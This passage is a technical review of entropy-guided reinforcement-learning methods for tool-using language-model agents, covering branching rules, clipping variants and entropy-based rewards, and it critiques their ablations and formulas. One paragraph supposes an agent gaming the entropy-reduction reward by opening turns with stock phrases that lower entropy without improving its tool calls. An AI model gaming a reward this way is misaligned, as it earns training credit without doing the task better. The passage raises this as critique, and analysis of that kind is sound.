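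Wang and colleagues control concentration both between and within trajectories. Their method, CBPO, completes six trajectories and then distributes up to ten branches. It looks for high-entropy positions throughout the text, not only after tool responses, and divides the priority of each position by

(1 + L)^0.2 · (1 + n)^0.2

where L is the number of branches already on the trajectory and n is the number at that position. One earlier branch elsewhere on the trajectory lowers the priority by 13%, and one at the same position lowers it by 24%. There are also hard limits of four branches per trajectory and three per position. CBPO compares all the available positions before assigning each branch, so a trajectory gains nothing by coming first in a list.

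CBPO does have separate ablations. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and measured average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Version | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full CBPO | 66.0 | 69.3 |
| Without the trajectory term | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| Without the position term | 64.5 | 67.8 |
| Without either term | 63.8 | 67.1 |

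The consistent pattern suggests that both terms help, but the differences depend on very few problems. AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 have 30 problems each, so one problem changes the five-benchmark average by about 0.67 points. Removing either term led to one fewer correct answer on each AIME test, which accounts for about 1.3 of the 1.5 points lost. Removing both led to three fewer correct answers across the two tests, which accounts for 2.0 of the 2.2 points lost.

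Wang and colleagues also varied the number of starting trajectories within a budget of 16. With the smaller model, average accuracy was 65.7 with four, 66.0 with six, 65.2 with eight and 64.3 with 12. Most of the difference between six and eight comes from a single AIME problem. If AEPO's accuracy also depends little on the split, pre-monitoring would barely affect it, since pre-monitoring rarely changes m by more than one. Wang and colleagues compare CBPO with ARPO but not with AEPO, so it is unclear whether CBPO's way of spreading branches works better than AEPO's penalty.

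## Whether high entropy marks a step worth exploring

ARPO and AEPO draw extra samples where entropy is high after a tool response. This helps only if the uncertainty reflects a choice that affects the outcome, and entropy does not directly measure whether it does.

Suppose an agent working on the perfume question could reach any of three states after a search, and that pursuing the right singer succeeds 90% of the time while pursuing the wrong one always fails.

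| State | Entropy (nats) | Success rate | Chance that two continuations earn different rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equivalent ways to introduce a query about the right singer | 1.39 | 90% | 18% |
| An even choice between the right singer and a wrong one | 0.69 | 45% | 50% |
| A 97% preference for the wrong singer | 0.13 | 2.7% | 5% |

An entropy rule would branch at the first state, although branching at the second would give training much more to compare. Branching at the first can still be useful, because it resamples everything that follows, including decisions that may matter.

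The third state ranks last on both measures, yet a success there would correct a serious mistake. Eight continuations from it would include a success only about 20% of the time. Choosing branch points better does little to correct a confident error like this. The agent would have to sample unlikely options more often, or training would have to supply a correct example.

### Entropy peaks away from tool calls

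*APPO* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high entropy marks a step worth exploring by sampling new continuations from individual tokens and measuring how often they were correct. Tokens with higher entropy did not consistently lead to more uncertain outcomes. The highest-entropy tokens were also spread throughout the agent's reasoning rather than concentrated around tool calls.

The second finding is compatible with a rise in entropy after tool responses. Suppose a trajectory has 600 tokens, 90 of them shortly after a tool response. If 20% of those 90 tokens and 8% of the rest have high entropy, tokens shortly after a response are 2.5 times as likely to have high entropy. But they make up only 18 of the about 59 high-entropy tokens, because most of the trajectory's tokens are in other places.

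Wang, Ma and colleagues list high-entropy tokens that include words that could redirect the reasoning, such as "verify" and "break". The list also includes "march" and "november", whose high entropy they attribute to rare vocabulary. That explanation is not entirely convincing for months, since an agent that hesitates between March and November may not know a date that the question depends on. Even then, resampling the month would only produce more guesses, so it would be more useful to branch before the agent decides whether to look up the date.

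### APPO's branching score

APPO, short for Agentic Procedural Policy Optimization, can branch at any token the model wrote. It scores token i by multiplying two quantities:

BS_i = Z( clip(Ω_i) ) · Z( H_i )

H is token entropy, and Z expresses a value as the number of standard deviations above or below the average for that trajectory. The other quantity, Ω, is called the future value:

Ω_i = exp( Σ γ^(j−i) log ρ_j ), summed over the tokens j after i

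Here ρ is the importance ratio, and γ is 2^(−1/32), so the weight on later tokens halves with every 32 tokens of distance from token i. Ω exceeds 1 when recent updates have made the text after token i more likely. Wang, Ma and colleagues use Ω as a low-compute proxy for uncertainty about the outcome, which they could otherwise estimate only by sampling many continuations from every token.

With the default settings, the agent starts four trajectories. The software scores the tokens in each trajectory and picks the three with the highest scores, and the model writes one continuation from each of those tokens. This gives 12 branches, for a total of 16 trajectories.

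The score has two odd properties. The reported clipping range is 1 to 1.2, and the weights on later tokens add up to about 46, so an average rise of 0.4% in the probability of each later token reaches the upper limit. Once candidates reach that limit, only entropy separates them. The score also multiplies two values that can both be negative, so a token one standard deviation below average on both gets +1, the same as a token one standard deviation above average on both.

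The future value also depends on a comparison between the changed policy and the old one. APPO branches during the policy update, which splits each batch into eight mini-batches. Before the first mini-batch, the two policies are identical, so every importance ratio is 1 and the future value can't be used to distinguish tokens.

Wang, Ma and colleagues also looked at the tokens selected by weighted sums of entropy and future value, and by future value alone. The sums still selected words such as "calculate" and "verify". When future value dominated, the score selected a special token where the model restated a conclusion. Evidently, training can make text more likely even where no decision remains open.

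They support the score with a theorem that branching according to it reduces the variance of the gradient compared with random branching. The proof uses a standard result that, with a fixed number of samples, the total variance of several estimated averages is lowest when each source is sampled in proportion to its standard deviation. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 at one point and 0.1 at another. Dividing eight branches evenly between them gives the two estimated averages a total variance of 0.065, while dividing the branches in proportion gives 0.045.

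But the theorem assumes that rewards vary more at points with higher branching scores, which is the claim that needs evidence. The same calculation would work for entropy if rewards varied more at points with higher entropy. Wang, Ma and colleagues acknowledge among the paper's limitations that they have no theoretical guarantee that their score is the best criterion.

### How APPO uses its branches

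APPO trains only on the initial trajectories, but the branches affect their advantages. APPO compares each initial trajectory's reward with the rewards of the initial trajectories and, separately, with those of the branches, then averages the two results. If all four initial trajectories fail but half of the branches succeed, the first comparison gives an advantage of 0 and the second gives −1, for an average of −0.5. Under plain GRPO, the four failures alone would provide no learning signal.

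This limits what exploration can achieve, because if a branch finds a better query, the update makes the failed trajectories less likely but does not directly make that query more likely. ARPO, by contrast, includes the successful branch in the update.

APPO also multiplies each token's advantage by 1 + 0.5F, where F is a clipped future value much like Ω. This term is meant to direct credit to influential decisions, but F has a reported range of only 1 to 1.2, so the factor lies between 1.5 and 1.6 and varies by less than 7% across tokens in the same trajectory.

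### Where APPO's gains come from

Across ten mathematics and question-answering datasets, APPO averaged 57.4 against ARPO's 55.3 with Llama3.1-8B, and 62.2 against 58.3 with Qwen2.5-7B. It also did better than ARPO on deep-search tasks, which require extended research on the web. With Qwen3-14B, APPO scored 46.6 on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and ARPO scored 43.7. Wang, Ma and colleagues do not compare APPO with AEPO.

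Their ablations cover the five knowledge-based datasets:

| Version | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ARPO | 55.8 | 52.7 |
| Full APPO | 57.9 | 58.1 |
| APPO, choosing branches by entropy alone | 57.0 | 56.3 |
| APPO, without the future-value factor in the advantage | 56.5 | 54.7 |
| APPO, without separate groups for branches | 56.8 | 56.0 |

(The ARPO figure for Llama is the average of its five reported scores.)

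Replacing APPO's branching score with entropy lowers performance by 0.9 points on Llama and 1.8 on Qwen, but APPO keeps more than half of its lead over ARPO on both models. This is modest evidence that the future value improves the choice of tokens, but it doesn't show that entropy is a poor guide. Entropy may work reasonably well when a method can compare every token in a finished trajectory, as APPO does.

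Removing the future-value factor from the advantage lowers performance more than changing where the agent branches does. That factor barely differs between tokens, so the drop may come partly from something else. Removing it also shrinks every advantage by at least a third, which makes the training signal smaller.

The number of starting trajectories does not explain APPO's lead over ARPO. APPO scored 57.9 on Qwen with eight initial trajectories and eight branches, the same split as ARPO. With only four trajectories, one initial and three branches, it scored 53.9, still above ARPO with 16. The reported dataset averages and results over several attempts do not show how much scores would vary between training runs, which matters for differences of one or two points. Wang, Ma and colleagues nevertheless argue that reporting these figures removes concerns about statistical significance.

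In one of their examples, the model has to divide 18 student representatives between two grades. It wrongly gives the greatest common divisor of 650 and 1170 as 50 and answers 6. In a branch that begins after that answer, the model corrects the divisor to 130 and answers 10. A late branch can therefore fix an earlier mistake without resampling the step that contains it, provided the model notices the error.

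In the other example, the agent must expand the acronym of an organisation that the Danish Football Union belongs to. It chooses UEFA, the European body, but the expected answer is FIFA. The branch that finds FIFA starts immediately after a search result, where ARPO would measure uncertainty. The example therefore illustrates the value of branching but not the need to look beyond tool responses.

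### Entropy reduction and useful calls

ARPO treats high entropy after a response as an opportunity to explore. Li, Wang and colleagues instead treat a fall in entropy as a sign that the call helped. In a pilot, they applied the before-and-after comparison described earlier to two fine-tuned models on three kinds of task, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether each call was useful. The average changes, in thousandths of a nat, were:

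| Tasks | Qwen3-8B, useful calls | Qwen3-8B, other calls | Llama3.1-8B, useful calls | Llama3.1-8B, other calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −37 | +18 | −41 | −1 |
| Search | −14 | +38 | +1 | +33 |
| Deep search | −23 | +3 | −30 | +2 |

In every comparison, entropy fell further, or rose less, after useful calls. Llama's useful search calls slightly raised entropy, although Li, Wang and colleagues write that useful calls consistently reduced it. These results are averages over many calls, so they don't show how accurately the change in entropy would identify a single useful call.

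The judge's ratings are not fully independent of entropy either. The judge saw the text that followed each tool response, and entropy was measured on that same text. If confident writing makes a call look more useful to the judge, that bias accounts for some of the correlation. A cleaner test would hide the text from the judge, or measure how often continuations succeed with and without the tool's response.

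A fall in entropy can also follow a misleading response. If a search returns one page that states the wrong singer's name as fact, the agent may become more certain and less accurate. The falls that Zhou and colleagues saw in trajectories with wrong answers may include such cases.

### Rewarding calls that reduce entropy

The two reward schemes of Li, Wang and colleagues build on this correlation. The sparse reward is F1 · m/n, where F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference, and m of the n tool calls lowered entropy. The dense reward applies to each call separately:

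F1 · (1 + αI)

Here I is 1 if the call lowered entropy and 0 otherwise, and α sets the size of the bonus. The update standardises these rewards over all calls in all attempts at the question, then applies each call's advantage to the reasoning that led to it. Both rewards are zero if the answer has no overlap with the reference, even if the call lowered entropy.

Li, Wang and colleagues compared these rewards with other methods under the same fine-tuning and training set-up. The accuracy figures below average two mathematics datasets and three question-answering datasets:

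| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.93 | 36.39 |
| ARPO | 37.92 | 37.37 |
| AEPO | 37.90 | Not reported |
| Sparse reward | 37.77 | 36.43 |
| Dense reward | 42.39 | 39.01 |

The dense reward did best on both models. ARPO beat GRPO on Llama, but both ARPO and AEPO scored below GRPO on Qwen. These results are a useful independent check on entropy-guided branching, although the differences are only about a point. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated each evaluation five times, which accounts for randomness in the answers but not in the training.

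The headline claims overstate the effects. One is that the sparse reward cut tool calls by 72.07% relative to the average baseline, but that figure divides the difference by the new number of calls. Dividing by the baseline gives reductions of about 35% for Qwen and 48% for Llama. The baselines also include models without reinforcement learning. Against GRPO alone, the reductions are 17% and 18%.

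The dense reward uses entropy but also credits calls separately, so its success doesn't establish that entropy is the right signal. A control could give the same bonus to the same number of randomly chosen calls. If accuracy still improved, the finer credit assignment would be responsible.

### Exploring uncertainty and rewarding certainty

A training method can sample more where entropy is high and still reward calls that lower it. In the perfume question, conflicting passages might make the agent uncertain, so ARPO starts several continuations. In one of them, the agent resolves the conflict by checking the manufacturer's website, and that call then receives a higher reward.

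The same response can trigger both rules because they measure different things. Suppose entropy averages 0.40 nats at the start of the trajectory and 0.60 in the reasoning just before a call. After the response, it averages 0.90 over the first 20 tokens and 0.45 over the next 180. ARPO's rule compares the first 20 tokens with the start of the trajectory and branches because entropy has risen by 0.50 nats. Li, Wang and colleagues' rule compares all 200 tokens, which average about 0.50, with the reasoning before the call, and gives the call a bonus because entropy has fallen by about 0.10.

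The sparse reward can favour a less accurate agent when good research first increases uncertainty. Suppose one agent trusts the first page it finds, becomes more certain and answers correctly 60% of the time. Another runs a search that exposes a disagreement, then a second search that resolves it, and answers correctly 95% of the time. With an ordinary reward for correct answers, the first agent averages 0.60 and the second 0.95. The sparse reward halves the second agent's score to about 0.48 because only one of its two calls lowered entropy, while the first agent still averages 0.60.

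The dense reward is less likely to cause this problem. With a 50% bonus, the first agent's only call earns 0.90 on average, while the second agent's calls earn 0.95 and about 1.43. Even the search that exposed the disagreement earns more than the first agent's call, but a large enough bonus would reverse that ordering.

Training could also lower entropy without improving the calls. An agent could start every turn after a tool response with the same stock phrase and continue in predictable language. It would then earn more bonuses and give ARPO fewer places to branch, but its choices would be unchanged. Comparing the intent of the next tool calls would show whether the agent had resolved its uncertainty or only changed how it writes.

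### Low entropy in coding agents

Coding agents give a reason not to treat low entropy as a sign of progress. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Doing More with Less Tokens*, studied agents that fix bugs and add features in software repositories. They averaged token entropy over each turn and found that low-entropy turns were more likely to show one of three problems:

- Repetition: the agent makes the same tool calls, with the same arguments, as in the previous turn.
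- Over-exploration: the agent does nothing but search for or read files for at least 15 turns in a row.
- Tool error: the response contains an explicit error from the tool. A failed software test doesn't count.

Repetition probably causes some of the low entropy, because a call that already appears in the context is easy to predict. The errors are more like the confident mistake in the opening example, since the agent writes a command with little uncertainty and the tool rejects it. Over-exploration is harder to judge, because reading files for 15 turns might be wasteful in a small project but necessary in a large one.

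An entropy-guided branching rule would tend to skip these turns. Branching there might not help much anyway, because an agent stuck in a loop would often make the same call again. Li, Jiang and colleagues instead penalise such turns in the update. Their method, HERO, finds the entropy level q that separates the lowest 20% of turns in a group of attempts. A turn with entropy h below q receives an extra advantage of

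−tanh( 1 − h/q )

before weighting. This is −0.46 for a turn at half the threshold, and it approaches −0.76 as entropy approaches zero.

They tested the choice of turns by training Qwen3.5-4B with different penalties and evaluating it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified:

| Turns penalised | Tasks resolved | Tokens per task (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 4.9 |
| A random 20% | 36.8% | 5.4 |
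| The 20% with the highest entropy | 36.0% | 6.0 |
| The 20% with the lowest entropy | 40.0% | 4.5 |

The random condition makes this a stronger test than comparing with GRPO alone. It shows that the benefit depends on which turns the update penalises, and that entropy helps identify them. The gain over no penalty is 11 tasks, averaged over three runs.

The result applies mainly to tasks that the agent can already solve, because HERO's efficiency terms, including this penalty, take effect only when more than 60% of the attempts at a task succeed (at least ten of the 16). The experiment also tests penalties, so it doesn't show whether high-entropy turns are good places to branch.

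HERO discourages low entropy, while the rewards of Li, Wang and colleagues encourage entropy to fall. The two methods don't necessarily conflict, because they measure different quantities. A turn can be less uncertain than the one before it without being among the least uncertain in the group. Repeated rewards for reducing entropy could still cause problems if they eventually pushed many turns into the range where Li, Jiang and colleagues found loops and errors.

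### Random branching as a control

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) shows how much branching can achieve without entropy. Its method, Tree-GRPO, treats each complete step of reasoning, tool call and response as a node in a tree. It starts M trajectories, picks N nodes at random from each, excluding final answers, and continues from them, repeating the selection L times. Because a node includes the tool's response, a new branch starts just after that response, as in ARPO.

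This produces M(1 + LN) trajectories. If branches start halfway through on average, generating them all takes about as much compute as M(1 + LN/2) complete trajectories. The published formula leaves out a factor of M in the second term, but the budgets in the experiments include it. With two initial trajectories and two branches from each, training gets six trajectories for about the compute of four complete ones.

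Ji and colleagues compared random branching with independent sampling at the same cost. With Qwen2.5-3B, the average scores on four datasets that require several searches were:

| Budget, in complete trajectories | Independent sampling | Best Tree-GRPO setting |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 14.9 | 31.6 |
| About 4 | 31.8 | 36.8 |
| About 8 | 31.4 | 36.4 |
| About 16 | 33.9 | 37.3 |

Part of this gain comes from how Tree-GRPO assigns credit. It scores each trajectory against others in the same tree and against the whole group, then adds the two advantages. When Ji and colleagues used only the comparison with the whole group, as plain GRPO does, the score at a budget of four was 33.8. Random branching alone therefore added 2.0 points, and the comparison within each tree added another 3.0.

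These results weaken the case that entropy explains ARPO's gains over GRPO, because some improvement can come from reusing prefixes and comparing continuations. Ji and colleagues argue that exploration is not a main bottleneck for current language-model agents, because pretrained models already know a good deal and their actions have a clear structure. They do not compare random with entropy-guided selection, so their experiments do not show how much entropy could add.

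To isolate that contribution, two training runs should differ only in how they choose which tool steps to branch from. One would use entropy and the other would choose at random, with the same starting model, update rule, number of branches and total compute. The random run should also start its branches as far into the trajectory as the entropy run does. Otherwise, an entropy rule that favours late steps might look more efficient only because late branches need fewer new tokens.

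For example, if the entropy rule makes three branches after first responses and five after second responses, the control would make the same number after each but choose the trajectories at random. It should also keep any limit on branches per trajectory. The experiment should measure accuracy, how often branches from the same step earn different rewards, and how often they make different tool calls. Training each version several times would show whether the difference between versions exceeds the ordinary variation between runs.

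A version of this test without training would take less compute. An experimenter could sample many continuations from every tool step of a fixed model and check whether entropy predicts how much their rewards vary. APPO's pilot study is a test of this kind across individual tokens, but it doesn't isolate the tokens after tool responses that ARPO relies on.

Zong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AT²PO*, come closer to the training experiment. Their method builds a tree of turns much like Tree-GRPO's, but it expands the turns with the highest values of

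H − α · (number of branches already at that point)

where H is estimated as the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the turn. The second term spreads branches across the tree. When the method selects a turn, the agent writes that turn again from the beginning, so it resamples the text in which the uncertainty appeared. This avoids the delay in the ARPO code described earlier.

Zong and colleagues report that entropy-guided expansion did better than random tree search with Qwen3-4B. This supports using entropy as a guide, at least when measured over whole turns. It does not directly test ARPO's rule, which uses only the first tokens after a tool response. The penalty on repeated branching could also contribute to the gain, so a strict control would apply the same penalty to random search.

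Their main comparison with Tree-GRPO is less informative because the two methods also use different policy updates. AT²PO computes and clips importance ratios per turn, while Tree-GRPO does so per token. Tree-GRPO was also highly unstable in their experiments and collapsed early on Qwen3 models, so a difference in final scores would mostly reflect that collapse.

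## Giving uncertain tokens more weight in the policy update

Branching may lead an agent to a useful action, but the agent learns that action only if the policy update makes its tokens more likely. Ordinary clipping can limit this increase when the tokens are rare. AEPO's policy update, which is separate from its changes to the rollout, therefore uses a different clipping rule and gives larger advantages to high-entropy tokens.

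### How clipping affects rare tokens

Clipping limits the relative change in a token's probability. With the usual margin of 0.2, in a successful trajectory, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 stops receiving a gradient once it rises above 0.6, and one that starts at 0.01 stops once it rises above 0.012. A token that starts above 0.83 never reaches the limit, because its probability cannot exceed 1.

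Rare tokens also reach the limit sooner. Suppose an update adds 0.3 to a token's raw score and leaves all other scores unchanged:

| Probability before | Probability after | Importance ratio | Above 1.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0135 | 1.35 | Yes |
| 0.50 | 0.574 | 1.15 | No |
| 0.90 | 0.924 | 1.03 | No |

A token can pass the limit before its own trajectory has contributed to an update. AEPO splits each batch of 128 into mini-batches of 16 and updates the model after each one. Suppose an agent reads two passages that name different singers, writes "However" with probability 0.01, and goes on to check the manufacturer's website. Earlier mini-batches may contain similar successful trajectories that raise the probability of "However" in this context to 0.015. By the time the update reaches this trajectory, the ratio is 1.5, so the token's gradient is zero.

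The token has still gained from the other trajectories, and its ratio returns to 1 when the agent samples the next batch, so clipping mostly slows learning rather than preventing it. With a margin of 0.2, a token whose probability rose by exactly 20% per batch would take 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5. With a margin of 0.28 and a 28% rise per batch, it would take 16. Real ratios can exceed these limits because other tokens' gradients can still change a clipped token's probability. The difference could matter in a short run such as AEPO's web-search training, which makes five passes through 1,000 questions, or about 39 batches.

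### Which tokens lose their gradients

Dong and colleagues examined clipping in the same pilot that revealed ARPO's concentrated branches. They recorded importance ratios and compared the ten tokens that clipping affected most in one training step under ARPO (margin 0.2) and DAPO (upper margin 0.28). High-entropy tokens included words that mark logical transitions or reflection, and some tokens in tool calls. Clipping removed gradients from such tokens whether or not they led to useful exploration. DAPO's higher limit reduced the problem, but it still clipped many tokens, with a similar mix of token types.

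Dong and colleagues argue that this locks the agent into fixed reasoning patterns early in training and keeps it from exploring other ways to use its tools. They report substantial clipping from the first policy update. That would be surprising if they mean the first mini-batch, because the policy has not changed since sampling and every ratio should be 1. They may mean the whole first batch. Small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model could also move some ratios away from 1.

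Ten tokens from one step are limited evidence for a broad claim. The effect of clipping also depends on the sign of the advantage. After a failure, when the advantage is negative, clipping can stop an update from further reducing a rare token's probability, which helps preserve exploration. To support the argument about tool use, an experiment would need to count the clipped tokens in successful trajectories and check whether they led to tool calls that the agent rarely makes.

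### High-entropy tokens in single-turn training

The focus on high-entropy tokens comes largely from work on training without tools. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only 20% exceeded 0.672 nats. The most uncertain tokens, which they call "forking tokens", included "however", "suppose" and "because", while the most certain were often word endings or parts of formulas.

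To test whether these tokens matter, they changed the sampling temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672 nats. Raising it for the uncertain tokens gave much better AIME scores than raising it for the rest, which could make the output nonsensical. Lowering it hurt scores more for the uncertain tokens than for the rest.

Wang, Yu and colleagues then trained base models with DAPO but let only the most uncertain 20% of tokens contribute to the gradient. The 8-billion-parameter model performed about as well as when trained on every token. The larger models scored higher than when trained on every token, by 5.21 points on AIME 2024 and 4.79 on AIME 2025 for the 14-billion-parameter model, and by 7.71 and 11.04 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Training only on the other 80% of tokens did much worse. Using the most uncertain 10% or 50% also did worse than using 20%.

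Confident tokens contribute little partly because their gradients are already small. Under the formula from SimpleTIR, the squared gradient at a position, averaged over the tokens that the model might draw, is proportional to

1 − Σ P(j)²

The squared gradient is 0.75 for four equally likely tokens and 0.06 when one token has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each. The uncertain position therefore has about 13 times the squared gradient even without extra weight. This difference doesn't explain why leaving out the confident tokens improved the larger models.

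Entropy-Modulated Policy Gradients (2025), a method for agents on long tasks, treats this imbalance as a problem. It scales updates in the opposite direction to AEPO, strengthening them on confident steps and weakening them on uncertain ones.

The single-turn results may not carry over to agents. In an agent's output, low-entropy tokens include the markers and syntax that make a tool call valid. Hao and colleagues found that training can corrupt these markers, so leaving low-entropy tokens out of the update could remove the training signal that keeps calls well formed.

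### AEPO's stop-gradient clipping

AEPO still clips the value of the objective but keeps part of the gradient. The derivation starts from the importance ratio ρ. The old policy is fixed during the update, so

∇ρ = ρ ∇log π

For a token with advantage A, the unclipped objective ρA has the gradient ρA ∇log π, so the gradient weight is ρ. When A is positive and ρ exceeds 1 + ε, standard clipping replaces the objective with the constant (1 + ε)A, whose gradient is zero.

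AEPO instead uses

(1 + ε) · ρ / sg(ρ) · A

where sg, short for stop-gradient, tells the software to treat a value as a constant when it computes derivatives. The fraction ρ/sg(ρ) always equals 1, so the objective still has the value (1 + ε)A. But its gradient is

(1 + ε) · ∇ρ / ρ · A = (1 + ε) A ∇log π

so the gradient weight is 1 + ε. (In one sentence, the AEPO paper says that the product of ρ and sg(ρ) equals 1, but its equations correctly use the fraction.)

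Suppose the token "However" from the earlier example has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.5. With an upper margin of 0.28, its gradient weight is 0 under standard clipping, 1.5 without clipping, and 1.28 under AEPO.

Dong and colleagues describe this as preserving the gradients of high-entropy tokens, but the rule applies to any token with a ratio above the limit and a positive advantage, regardless of its entropy. They note that importance ratios correlate positively with entropy, so the rule reaches uncertain tokens indirectly. The correlation makes sense because a token with probability 0.97 under the old policy cannot have a ratio above about 1.03.

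A rare token can have a high ratio even when entropy is low, so checking the ratio is better than checking entropy in such cases. In the opening section's example, an agent searches with probability 0.97 and opens a Python call with probability 0.01, so an entropy rule would skip the position. If training raises the probability of the Python call to 0.015, the ratio is 1.5, and AEPO's clipping rule keeps the token's gradient if the call leads to a success.

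### DAPO, CISPO and GPPO

DAPO raises only the upper clipping limit, so a token's gradient still drops to zero once its ratio exceeds 1.28. CISPO, introduced with the MiniMax-M1 model, instead limits the weight on each token's gradient, so every token continues to contribute. GPPO, from *Klear-Reasoner*, keeps a scaled gradient where standard clipping would set it to zero.

The table shows the gradient weights that follow from the formulas in the AEPO paper. Standard clipping uses lower and upper margins of 0.2, and the other methods use 0.2 and 0.28. GPPO's two scaling factors are both set to 1 here. The update multiplies each weight by the advantage.

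| Advantage | Ratio | Standard | DAPO | CISPO | GPPO | AEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Positive | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Negative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.28 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

AEPO uses GPPO's rule but sets the scaling factor for failed trajectories to zero. When the probability of a token in a failed trajectory has already fallen below the limit, GPPO and CISPO keep pushing it down, but AEPO stops. Dong and colleagues say agent training is particularly sensitive to these extra penalties. This is plausible, because a failed trajectory may contain good tool calls that the agent should not learn to avoid.

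As the last row shows, AEPO, like standard clipping, sets no upper limit on the weight of a token in a failed trajectory. Xue and colleagues linked this missing limit to unstable multi-turn training. CISPO limits the weight to 1.28.

Dong and colleagues compared all of these methods on ten mathematics and question-answering datasets:

| Method | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.1 | 56.5 |
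| DAPO | 50.4 | 54.8 |
| CISPO | 51.0 | 57.2 |
| GPPO | 51.5 | 57.5 |
| ARPO | 55.3 | 58.3 |
| AEPO | 56.3 | 60.1 |

Changing how clipping works had little effect on its own. GPPO beat GRPO by 0.4 points on Llama and 1.0 on Qwen, while CISPO was 0.1 points worse than GRPO on Llama and 0.7 better on Qwen. ARPO improved on GRPO by more than either method while using standard clipping. AEPO's lead over ARPO reflects all of its changes together, so adding only the clipping rule to ARPO would show how much that rule helps.

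### AEPO's entropy-aware advantage

The second change to AEPO's update multiplies each token's advantage by a factor based on its entropy:

A × (1 + a z)

Here z is how many standard deviations the token's entropy is above or below the mean, and a is 0.2, so a token two standard deviations above the mean gets 1.4 times the usual advantage. The software calculates the factor before the update and treats it as a constant.

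Suppose 80% of an agent's tokens have an entropy of 0.05 nats and 20% have 1.2 nats. The mean is 0.28 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so the uncertain tokens lie two standard deviations above the mean and the others half a standard deviation below. The uncertain tokens get a factor of 1.4 and the others get 0.9. These factors average 1 across all tokens, so the method shifts weight towards uncertain tokens without increasing the average weight.

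Dong and colleagues present this as a larger reward for tokens that are correct but uncertain, but the same factor also increases penalties. In the perfume example, it would raise the advantage of a token two standard deviations above the mean from +1.73 to +2.42 in the successful attempt, and lower it from −0.58 to −0.81 in the attempt that answered only "McComb". If that token is part of a good search query in the failed attempt, the update discourages the query 1.4 times as strongly.

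This factor makes the model learn faster at uncertain positions, which may reduce exploration there. In the earlier example of an agent that can search again, answer or run Python, an update that favoured the usual choice lowered entropy from 0.90 to 0.86 nats. With the advantages multiplied by 1.4, the same update lowers it to 0.84. If the rare choice works best, the factor makes entropy rise faster.

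The full algorithm at the end of the AEPO paper has a different formula:

A × (1 + z)^a

With this formula, a token two standard deviations above the mean gets a factor of about 1.25 instead of 1.4. For a token more than one standard deviation below the mean, the formula raises a negative number to the power 0.2, which standard software does not evaluate to a real number. The experiments therefore more likely used the version in the main text.

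### AEPO's entropy and accuracy curves

Dong and colleagues tracked policy entropy and validation accuracy during training on the ten datasets. They report that entropy was often unstable in the methods that modify clipping, and that performance then collapsed. AEPO's entropy was steadier than the other methods'. The researchers conclude that high, stable entropy generally helps accuracy keep improving.

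The curves show that AEPO avoided a collapse in that set-up, but not why. AEPO also generates different trajectories, and its branches can change which tokens enter the entropy average. Some competing methods show no obvious collapse in their final scores. GPPO and CISPO both finished above GRPO on Qwen, although those scores could come from checkpoints saved before performance declined.

Average policy entropy could also stay level while tool choices become more uniform, because more varied wording in the agent's reasoning can offset its greater certainty about tool calls. To show that AEPO preserves exploration of tools, the entropy curves would need to separate tokens that affect tool calls from the rest.

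### A bonus after tool responses

Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, limit the entropy factor to uncertain tokens that follow a tool response. They trained models to solve mathematics problems with Python. Their method, TAO-RL, finds the 20% of post-tool tokens with the highest entropy and applies

A × (1 + a g z)

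where g is 1 for the selected tokens and 0 for all others. The definition includes every token that follows a tool's execution, with no limit on distance. If an agent first calls Python a quarter of the way through its output, most of the remaining text is eligible. The method is therefore less focused on the moment after a response than ARPO, which measures a short run of tokens there.

Cao and colleagues set a to 0.01, so a selected token two standard deviations above the mean has its advantage multiplied by only 1.02. Raising a to 0.1, which would make that factor 1.2, substantially reduced performance on all seven benchmarks. AEPO uses a value of 0.2 for all tokens.

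TAO-RL also filters the training data. It drops questions on which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and removes failed attempts in which no tool call ran successfully. According to the formula, this includes failed attempts that never called a tool. As a result, only failed attempts with a successful tool call can be penalized. This could discourage tool use, but the trained agent made slightly more tool calls than one trained with SimpleTIR.

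The results below are for the Qwen2.5-7B base model. Accuracy is the average over six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per problem, and the number of calls is the average over five benchmarks. "Plain tool training" uses neither the filter nor the entropy factor.

| Method | Accuracy | Tool calls per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain tool training | 20.7 | 0.56 |
| AEPO | 28.1 | 3.24 |
| TAO-RL's filter alone | 41.6 | Not reported |
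| SimpleTIR | 43.4 | 1.71 |
| Full TAO-RL | 45.4 | 1.92 |

Filtering accounts for most of the gain over plain tool training. Adding the entropy factor to the filter gains another 3.9 points, which is a lot for changing some tokens' advantages by a few per cent. The effect may be real and build up over training, but two runs could also differ this much by chance. Repeating both versions with several random seeds would help settle this. Cao and colleagues also tested the entropy factor with a different filter, and that version averaged 44.5. This test does not isolate the effect of entropy because the filter still removed trajectories with badly formatted code.

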